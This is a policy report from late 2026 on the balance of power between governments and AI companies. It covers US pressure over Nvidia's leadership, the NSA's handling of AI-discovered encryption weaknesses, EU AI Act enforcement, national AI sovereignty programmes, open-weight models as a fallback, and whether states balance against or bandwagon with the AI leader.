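In November 2026, Nvidia's board changed its mind about who should run the company after Trump applied pressure without issuing a formal order. According to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*, Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of spying for Beijing. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as its first chairman. Nvidia staff, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition for Huang's return.

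On 16 November Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang came back. The next day Huang offered to return, but Jones announced that the board had unanimously accepted his resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. That weekend Trump joined a board meeting by phone, while Vice President JD Vance led a 72-hour effort to persuade the directors, according to a CNN report described in Mint's *Inside Trump's Secret Mission to Bring Jensen Huang Back To Nvidia*. The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

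Nvidia's board reversed a unanimous decision within six days, although no law gives the president the right to choose the company's chief executive. Nvidia said that senior officials had given it information about Huang that made it confident he posed no security risk. A board worried about espionage needed that assurance and could hardly have got it from anyone but the White House.

Nvidia had reasons besides Trump's pressure to bring Huang back. Many employees and shareholders wanted him, and traders who had bet against Nvidia's shares had paper losses of about $12 billion on the day he returned, according to Lidovky.cz's *Trump vydělal na růstu akcií Nvidie až 15 milionů dolarů*. Trump claimed credit for the result, so his account is poor evidence of how much of it he caused. Lidovky.cz also reports that Trump made up to $15 million from the rise in Nvidia's shares, which makes it harder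 to separate the state's interests from his own.

Trump intervened because he considered Nvidia's stability vital to investors, the wider economy and America's lead in AI. The affair is therefore evidence that the government both influences Nvidia and depends on it. Despite the president's support, Nvidia still faced trouble from the rest of the government. Members of Congress, who had arranged to question Huang in December, asked why the board had acted first. The FBI had been investigating, and four days after the resignation the Commerce Department published the rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad.

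### Who learns of a new capability, and when

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling US officials in the summer of 2026 that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. No outsider could have seen this progress. The companies told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and everyone involved kept the secret for months.

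The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. In one version of the request, only small, tightly defined teams would continue the research, in close coordination with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

On 2 December the NSA warned the public that AI companies had found previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, and urged the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move faster to stronger standards. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the weaknesses. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses, promptly told the government, and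 consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

Company researchers therefore knew about the discovery first, followed by the NSA and CAISI, and then at least one allied government. The United States briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Everyone else learned in December that a problem existed, but not which algorithms it affected. The companies also withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

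Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery much more openly. Its Mythos Preview model helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, and published the attack the next month. But people were not yet relying on HAWK, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that protects the internet today. The case for secrecy is stronger for more important discoveries, so the first people to learn of them have exclusive knowledge for longer.

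Early knowledge of weaknesses lets a government protect its own networks before others learn of the risk. It might also help an agency read other countries' messages, though there is no public evidence that the NSA has used the findings that way. The NSA may already have known of some of the weaknesses, since much of its work is secret.

The government probably had less control over the research than over Fable. The joint statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and the companies appeared to confirm they were still running tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The request was informal, which left them much more room to disagree than a legal order would have.

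VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. But in the summer, a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true only if companies withdraw models after advice they are formally free to ignore. If VandeHei is right, the public record understates the government's power, because outsiders can't count the models that were never released.

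### What each side can withhold

Expertise is probably the companies' greatest advantage. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models thoroughly. Other agencies need the companies' help even to supervise them, and an official who relies on a company's engineers to explain a risk may find it hard to overrule those engineers.

Unreleased models add to the firms' advantage, since officials can't regulate a capability they don't know about. The companies have promised to tell officials more, but most of these commitments are voluntary. On 3 December 2026, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for an AI accord the companies had signed. The firms agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's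 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding.

AI firms have much more economic leverage over small states than over large ones. Singh and Reuel think companies could prevent strict regulation in a country like Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024, by threatening to leave. A frontier developer can't easily make that threat to the United States, because nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is there and American export law would still cover many of the chips if the company moved.

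The same dependence on place and hardware exposes the firms to pressure from their government. Anthropic rents its compute from companies such as Amazon and SpaceX, so Washington could put pressure on those suppliers as well. Nvidia needs licences for much of its foreign trade. In April 2026, Huang said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 percent to zero, Semafor reports. Nvidia says its exclusion from China has helped competitors attract customers and developers and then challenge it elsewhere. Despite his access to Trump, Huang had not recovered the company's largest lost market.

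Officials have powerful tools, but many would do too much damage to use in ordinary disagreements. The U.S. government could cut a leading laboratory off from chips or electricity, but the country, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, would lose much of what the laboratory produces. The government is therefore more likely to win quick, specific concessions than to run the companies day to day. The companies Bremmer describes make important decisions without asking anyone, but in 2026 the leading American ones did so within limits the government could tighten at short notice.

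### Can the European Union constrain them?

The European Union is a harder test of state power, because none of the leading AI firms is European. It can set the conditions for selling in a market of about 450 million people, but it can't threaten to take away the firms' headquarters, main data centres or military contracts.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict its sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

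Suppose an American company has an annual turnover of $40 billion, including $8 billion from the EU. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, or 15 percent of a year's European turnover. A ban would cost the company the whole $8 billion every year. The threat of a ban is therefore much stronger than the threat of a fine, but it is limited, because the company would do better to leave if obeying a rule cost more than it earned in Europe.

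Companies sometimes keep products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld new models there that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Losing such products hurts European users and businesses too, so the Commission can't threaten a ban lightly. Singh and Reuel expect many companies to follow European rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, because one set of procedures is cheaper than several. This is plausible for paperwork and safety tests, which a company can do once for all its customers, but less plausible for rules that make the product worse or delay its release.

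The AI Act also has the least effect on models that companies have not yet released, where the companies' advantage is greatest. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could use a powerful model inside its American offices for months, to find weaknesses in encryption or to build the next model, before most of the Act's requirements applied.

The EU cannot force a company to keep serving Europe if the US government forbids it. European users lost access to Fable in June because of an American order, and the AI Act gave the Commission no way to restore it. The EU's enforcement powers are a few months old, so their effect on the largest developers is still mostly unproven. But their design gives the EU some influence over the models Europeans buy, and much less over what the developers build or whom they supply.

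### Does rivalry among American laboratories help other countries?

A customer refused by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google. All three firms need revenue, which pushes them to release their models and sell them abroad, so other countries get access sooner. But the US government can restrict all three. Around the time of the order against Anthropic, US officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

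To see how much this matters, suppose a ministry in Southland buys AI from firms in Northland. Each year, every firm has an independent 10 percent chance of cutting the ministry off for reasons of its own, and Northland's government has a 5 percent chance of ordering all its firms to do so. The last row adds one supplier from a third country, where the firm and the government pose the same risks but decide independently.

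| The ministry's suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One Northland firm | 14.5 percent |
| Two Northland firms | 6 percent |
| Five Northland firms | 5 percent |
| Five Northland firms and one from a third country | 0.7 percent |

A second Northland firm helps a lot, since the ministry no longer depends on one company's goodwill. Three more hardly help, because Northland's government could still order all of them to cut off the ministry. One supplier under a different government reduces the danger far more, even if it is no more reliable than the others. That supplier would probably be Chinese, with models some months behind, and if a war broke out, its government might cut off access at the same time as Washington.

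Competition among American AI companies may strengthen Washington's position. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and a company that resists an official request has to consider that a competitor may accept it. The companies could resist better together, and they sometimes cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI published their cryptography statement jointly, and after the June order Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft common standards for judging safeguard failures. But those standards are partly meant to indicate when governments should act, and American officials are closely involved in writing them. Such a system would make decisions more predictable for foreign governments, but they would still have no vote on those decisions.

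## What is AI sovereignty, and how much of it can a country have?

Foreign governments have no say in what the US government lets American companies sell, so dozens of them have drawn up plans to depend less on those companies. They call this goal AI sovereignty. Full sovereignty would mean that no other state or firm could stop a country's decisions about AI, and no country has that. Even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its best chips. A country's degree of sovereignty depends on what would keep working, and for how long, if a supplier refused to sell.

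### How sovereignty became a matter of security

Governments first asserted sovereignty over content and data on the internet, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China's Great Firewall and restrictions on service providers drove out Google and Yahoo. The European Union wrote rules on personal data and hoped the rest of the world would adopt them. Other countries required companies to store data inside their borders. Some early AI strategies were mainly industrial policy. Germany's 2018 strategy promoted "Made in Germany" AI to build on the country's economic strengths, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026).

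Foreign governments can sometimes obtain data even when a country stores it at home. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. That would include records in a Microsoft data centre in Paris. Chatham House reports that a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Chinese suppliers are no safer, since China's National Intelligence Law requires them to cooperate with the security services.

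Export controls also made countries fear being cut off. In June 2026, an American order that took two Anthropic models offline showed how little warning foreign users might get.

Armed forces have the most to lose from depending on foreign suppliers. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request. France sold India Rafale fighter jets but kept the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons to the jets.

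Gupta also describes a "soft kill switch", where a supplier slows a military AI system or quietly replaces its model with a weaker one. The customer might never be able to prove it. The risk is plausible, but she gives no case in which a government has done this.

### Three definitions

South Korea's lead AI strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty. The stack consists of the layers AI depends on, from minerals and chips to models and applications. A country with the full stack would not rely on a foreign company or government for any critical part. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can achieve this, because each layer has its own chokepoints and different countries control them.

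A report co-published by the Brookings Institution defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and insists on systems it can move between suppliers. This is more realistic than full independence, but loose enough that a government could describe a larger contract with Microsoft as a step towards sovereignty. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings, and all of them gain if countries keep buying. Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings.

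A third approach treats sovereignty as the power to make rules for technology that others build, as the EU does with its AI Act. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) call this soft sovereignty and argue that it fails just when a country needs it, because whoever owns the models and chips can withdraw them. They propose backing the rules with a small pool of compute shared by several countries. The pool would be large enough to keep critical services running during a cut-off, so that its members could negotiate from a tolerable position.

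García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that several dependent countries sharing a data centre full of American chips are still dependent, but they argue that the pool would make their dependence reversible. This modest claim suggests testing every kind of sovereignty programme by asking what its owner could still run the day after American supplies stopped.

### What a country can own, rent or replace

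How much AI sovereignty a country can have differs by layer. The question matters most to middle powers, which have substantial economic or technical strength but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

| Layer | What a middle power can do | What happens if American supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy them, and perhaps make weaker ones | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't add more |
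| Data centres and electricity | Build and own them | They remain, though American operators may leave |
| Cloud services | Rent them, mostly from American firms | Service can end at once |
| Closed models | Rent them | Access can end at once |
| Open-weight models | Download them, or train its own | Existing copies keep working |
| Data | Own it | It remains, if a domestic company stores it |
| Skills | Train people and try to keep them | The people remain |

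Owning chips protects a country from an import cutoff only for a while, because its share of the world's compute soon shrinks as other countries add more. Suppose a country has 3 percent of the world's compute when its imports stop, and the world's total keeps tripling every year. Its share falls to 1 percent after one year and to about 0.1 percent after three, even if every chip still works.

Middle powers are in a stronger position on electricity. Chatham House thinks energy may give them more leverage than any other input if it becomes AI's main bottleneck. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates that make data centres cheaper to cool.

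Cloud services are harder to replace. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have nearly two-thirds of the market, and Gaia-X, a European attempt to build an alternative, has struggled. A ministry that has written its software around one company's interfaces can become locked in without deciding to, because it may have to rewrite much of that software before it can move.

Countries already own the data layer of AI. Japanese factories, for example, have decades of records from their machines, and federated training lets several companies improve a shared model without raw data leaving their plants. Skilled people are more mobile than data. Britain trained the researchers who founded DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million.

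### Four strategies and what they cost

Since no middle power can own every layer, Chatham House suggests four strategies for getting more control without full independence.

The first is to specialise in something that everyone needs. The Netherlands has done this through ASML, whose monopoly gives the country strong bargaining power but doesn't provide Dutch hospitals with a model or a data centre. The monopoly also draws the Netherlands into other countries' disputes over export controls. A government that wants to copy the Dutch would have to guess which product will be as scarce in the 2030s, and invest heavily before it knows whether it guessed right.

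A country can also align itself with one of the two leaders, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. The Emirates provided money, energy and political support, and in return got access to advanced American models and a place in OpenAI's data centre programme. But it has few other options if American priorities change. Alignment can make a country a target too. In the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

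Sharing means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other countries. The EU has gone furthest, but its members argue over who will host the data centres and who will pay, which causes delays. Pooling by itself also doesn't replace the American cloud companies that nearly all EU members rely on.

Japan hedges by renting American cloud services and frontier models while also working with domestic firms such as SoftBank and paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging requires engineers who can make many suppliers' products work together, and a country that also buys from China may make all its suppliers suspicious.

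Few governments follow only one of these strategies. The Netherlands also shares through the EU, and Japan specialises in silicon wafers and robots.

### Europe's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with far more chips than any European AI data centre has today. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones, or 600,000 in all. If they were all Nvidia B200s, they would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise that figure, but OpenAI's computing power will have grown too.

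The headline budget is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion is public money. That is about what the five American hyperscalers plan to spend in 18 days of 2026. Much of it is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* sets out the EU's maximum contribution per site, which national governments have to match:

| Sites | First phase, each | Second phase, each | EU total |
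|---|---|---|---|
| Four medium | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Three large | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

The EU has firmly committed to only the first phase, worth €1 billion across the seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that the member states haven't agreed on. Under the size rules in CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the first phase would provide roughly 250,000 of the 600,000 chips.

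Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said it had expected four or five proposals and received expressions of interest in 77 projects, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But the Commission extended the November deadline because governments needed more time to arrange funding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the new deadlines at 3 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. Operators have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open their sites, so the first may not run until late 2028 or later.

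Some bidders doubt that they will find customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a second-hand account of interviews with people in the industry, reports that few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The tender requires sites to split their capacity equally between training and running models, but the industry estimates that about 30 percent of demand is for training and 70 percent for running. If that is right, a site that filled the half reserved for running models would still leave more than a quarter of its total capacity idle.

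If American supply stopped tomorrow, the gigafactories would probably not open as planned. The rules allow chips from Europe or "likeminded countries", but the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American. If supply stopped after the sites opened, they could keep running open-weight or European models on the chips they had. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that together the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute, so this would be a real gain, though it would shrink each year without new chips.

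### Japan and South Korea

Japan has a narrower aim than Europe. Noetra, a company with 44 investors including Sony, Honda, NEC and SoftBank, plans to build AI models for robots and factories, where Japan already has expertise and data. Its data centre will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and draw 140 megawatts. Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* reports that construction will start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Noetra plans to build its first language model by March 2027, before the data centre exists, so it will have to train that model on somebody else's chips.

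Japan's government is initially providing 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion), and could raise this to about $6.1 billion over five years if the project passes annual reviews. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* cites estimates that the racks of Nvidia equipment alone would cost $1.9 to $2.7 billion, so they could cost about as much as the government is initially providing. Nvidia also supplies the networking and software.

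If American supply stopped before 2028, Noetra would have no data centre of its own. If it stopped later, Noetra could keep training models while its chips lasted, and Japanese manufacturers would still have the weights it had shared with them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that Japan's data and robotics give it leverage but not sovereignty over compute.

South Korea began with models. In June 2025 its government launched a competition for five teams to build national models, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. The government lends the teams chips and eliminates teams in rounds. Three remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and the government plans to choose two winners in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that a fourth, Motif Technologies, was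 eliminated in August despite strong results on global benchmarks.

Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap with the leading companies had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The government has therefore proposed a second, larger programme to build a frontier model. It would cost 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), with 82 percent going on more chips. Critics asked how this differed from the first programme, which had almost the same goal. Officials had set a target relative to companies they couldn't keep up with, and any country that does so may have to pay for a second programme.

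The competition still produced notable models. Epoch AI, cited by Brookings, counted eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. South Korea's programme would probably survive a cut-off of American supply better than the others described here. Its teams would keep their models, their engineers and the Nvidia chips already in the country. Washington would also hesitate to cut off supply, because Nvidia depends on Korean memory chips.

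### The Emirates and India

The Emirates' planned Stargate UAE cluster, at one gigawatt, would have about seven times the power of Noetra's data centre, but it might give its host less control. If Washington ordered the project's American partners to stop, the Emirates would keep the buildings and the electricity but lose OpenAI's closed models. They could run open-weight models instead only if they kept physical control of the chips and had people who could run the site.

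Saudi Arabia has spread its risk a little more. Humain is paying for Arabic-language models, and Huawei's cloud business serves the Saudi government. Some public services could therefore keep running after an American cut-off, but they would depend on China instead.

India's AI ambitions far exceed the hardware it controls. At a summit in February 2026, it attracted $200 billion in investment commitments and presented itself as a creator of AI. According to Gupta, the government's IndiaAI Mission has deployed more than 38,000 chips, all foreign, and about 90 percent of the country's AI compute runs on American servers. Even if every chip matched an H100, the Mission's total would be about 2 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If India were cut off from American AI services, the Mission's own chips could keep selected public services and research projects running, but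 Indian companies would lose the American cloud services and closed models they use.

### New centres of AI, or new customers for Nvidia?

Gupta calls sovereignty programmes an illusion because they end in buying more foreign chips, and the budgets support her claim. South Korea's new programme spends most of its money on chips, equipment from Nvidia may cost as much as Japan's whole first grant, and Fakti.bg reports that public money for the European sites covers only the chips.

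But buying chips changes the kind of dependence. A ministry that rents a closed model can lose it within hours of an American order. If it runs an open-weight model on its own chips, the same order prevents the ministry from expanding its service but doesn't shut the service down. By the strict definition, this makes the country more sovereign, because it can make more decisions that nobody abroad can stop in time.

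The purchases also give Nvidia and the American government structural power over the buyer. Once engineers have learned Nvidia's software and written their programs for it, the next purchase is more likely to be from Nvidia too. A government that will need American export licences again in three years has a reason to avoid offending Washington now.

There is less evidence of new centres of capability. None of these programmes has produced a model that matches the leading ones, and only South Korea's has produced several that outsiders rank as notable. Mistral, the French company that Europeans most often name as their champion, still develops models, but it increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. The programmes bring the most lasting benefit when the country ends up with its own model weights, data and experienced engineers. A data centre run by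 an American company to serve closed American models adds jobs and computing speed but gives the country very little control.

### Are open weights a real fallback?

Open weights look like the cheapest protection against a cut-off, since no government can recall a downloaded model. Several "national" models already depend on them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0 turned out to be a version of DeepSeek V3, though Rakuten had launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Another government-funded Japanese model and Singapore's flagship, Sea-Lion, are based on Alibaba's Qwen.

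These countries can keep running the models they have without China's permission, but in effect they need it to get the next version. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the weights of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the parameter threshold, although the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

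The draft promises easier licences for open-source technology, so it may change little at first. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the flow of open models, but hasn't yet done so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a July speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source and immediately afterwards called for security and control, and concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two.

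China's proposed export controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through apps and online interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). This exemption does little for countries that want sovereignty. Under the strictest reading of the rules, they could rent the best Chinese models but not keep a copy, as is already the case with the best American models.

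Companies may also restrict their models before the government makes them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber skills of their newest models. A weakened model would be less useful to a government that hoped to test its own defences with it.

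A country also needs chips to run open-weight models. Mozilla lists 64 chips for serving Kimi K3, so India's 38,000 could run about 590 copies if all of them were suitable, and fewer if researchers needed some for training. That might be enough for ministries and hospitals, but not for a population of more than a billion.

Open weights are therefore a good fallback for work that doesn't get harder with time, such as sorting a tax office's letters, where the same model can be used for years. They are a poor fallback for defence against hackers, who will have newer models each month. The sensible precaution is to download the best open models now, keep enough chips to run them and practise switching to them, because next year's models may not be available.

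### The argument for buying instead

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that most middle powers should stop trying to build leading models and bargain for guaranteed access to models built elsewhere. He argues that small differences in AI may decide competition between firms, and between attackers and defenders, so models slightly behind the best may not be adequate. He also thinks no middle power can catch up, because the leaders are expanding their data centres faster than anyone else plans to. A failing national project also does harm for years, he argues, because ministers who have paid for it don't want to admit the mistake and may push firms and officials into using its inferior products.

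Leicht proposes trading "compute for access". A country would host data centres and sign a long-term, government-backed agreement that guarantees supply to the state and to private firms. He says the agreement should address three risks. A supplier may raise prices, which a country can resist if it is able to switch to another. It may ration supply when chips are short, so the country needs several suppliers and some compute at home. Or it may cut the country off, which Leicht accepts no contract can rule out.

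A simple example shows where his argument is strongest. Suppose that, before counting what each policy costs, the best imported AI is worth 100 a year to Southland and a domestic model is worth 60. Suppose also that Southland has a 5 percent chance each year of losing all AI imports for the whole year.

| Southland's policy | Value in a normal year | Value in a cut-off year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
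| Use imports only | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Use the domestic model only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Use imports and keep the domestic model in reserve | 100 | 60 | 98 |

Making everyone use the domestic model is by far the worst policy. It would beat relying on imports only if the chance of a cut-off were above 40 percent. The reserve is worth 3 a year, so it makes sense only if it costs less than that. But if hospitals and power grids would fail without AI, a cut-off might do damage worth 200 on top of the lost benefits, and the reserve would then be worth 13 a year. A reserve may also make a cut-off less likely, because a country that would suffer less from one would concede less to avoid it.

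The guarantee is the weak point in Leicht's plan, because an agreement with OpenAI does not bind the US Commerce Department, and one administration's promise may not bind the next. The technology deal between Britain and the United States, which he considers the closest arrangement to his proposal, has stalled. He also helped write a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so his perspective is partly the seller's. Buyers get better terms if they have something to withhold, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips, and that depends on having already built an industry.

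Leicht's precautions bring him close to García-Herrero and Dutta's position. He wants secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a company such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies. He still differs from García-Herrero and Dutta over how much to spend on such precautions. The fallback would need funding through all the years when imported models were better and nobody needed it.

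## Will other states unite against a leader or line up behind it?

A state that cannot match the leader in AI can join other states against it (balancing) or join the leader (bandwagoning). The leader will meet more resistance as it gets stronger if most states balance, but if most bandwagon, its lead will bring it partners, minerals and customers, which will tend to widen that lead.

### What realists expect

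Realism, a school of international relations, starts from the premise that no authority exists above states. Nobody can enforce a promise between two governments, so each has to look after its own survival. Kenneth Waltz concluded in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states therefore tend to balance against whichever state is becoming dominant, by arming themselves or forming alliances. They do this because a state strong enough to protect them could also coerce them.

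The Cold War doesn't fit the idea that states unite against the strongest power well, because Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States, the stronger of the two superpowers. Stephen Walt's explanation, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), is that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on a state's total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. The Soviet Union was weaker, but its army was in the middle of Europe.

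Walt thought bandwagoning was rare and mostly limited to weak states with no useful allies. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states also join the stronger side for gain, as Italy did in June 1940 when Germany had nearly beaten France.

Applied to AI, these ideas give different predictions, including about the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026:

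| Theory | Response to America's lead in AI | Effect of the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing against power | Side with China or build an alternative | Small, since the lead already existed |
| Balancing against threats | Side against whichever of the two seems more dangerous | Pushes some states away from the United States |
| Bandwagoning | Join the United States to get chips and models | Pushes states closer, so that they stay on the approved side |

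Foreign reactions to the order mostly fit the second row. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, found that people abroad worried less about what the models could do than about an American "kill switch". Governments' actions fit the third row better. By 26 June, two weeks after the order, 35 governments had signed an American statement on AI cooperation. Negotiations probably began before the order, so the signatures are only weak evidence for bandwagoning.

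Balancing against America's chips is also difficult. Alliances usually work by pooling their members' strength, but all other countries combined, including China, have only 28 percent of AI compute. Refusing to sell would have far more effect, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop most production of new American AI chips. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan also faces a threat from China. So on Walt's theory, they are among the places with the least reason to balance against the United States, even though they are the best able to do it.

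### Why there may be no time

States have usually been slow to unite against a leader. Germany passed the first law for its new battle fleet in 1898, and Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France six years later, in 1904, and with Russia in 1907. The AI groupings of 2026 formed faster, but not fast enough to stop a sudden lead. China proposed its organisation in July 2025 and became the first country to ratify the founding agreement 16 months later, in November 2026. That is more than twice the average of seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones.

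If AI progress keeps accelerating, a lead also looks harmless until late in the race. On the accelerating curve worked out earlier, a seven-month lead makes the leader only 1.6 times as capable as its follower a year before growth reaches its limit, but eight times as capable a month before. Governments that wait for clear evidence would then have only weeks to form an alliance. They might not see the evidence at all. In 2026, for example, American companies and officials kept a discovery about weaknesses in encryption secret for months.

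A very large lead can also make balancing look pointless. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was so far ahead after the Cold War that no coalition could easily match it. If one state pulled ahead in AI fast enough, others could have very little time to act between first seeing a need to balance and deciding it was hopeless.

States could avoid this by acting on forecasts, but they would then take on the burdens of an alliance and anger the leader over an advantage that might never appear.

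### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. It covers the supply chain from minerals to AI models, and its stated aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use that reliance to apply pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes it as the front end of an American effort to promote US technology abroad.

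Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including the European Union, which joined in June after France initially objected. The projects so far are small. According to IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, cited a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum at Stanford University.

On 15 November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, its five founding partners, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Neither the EU nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, signed. The declaration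 proposes five working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints part of the text.

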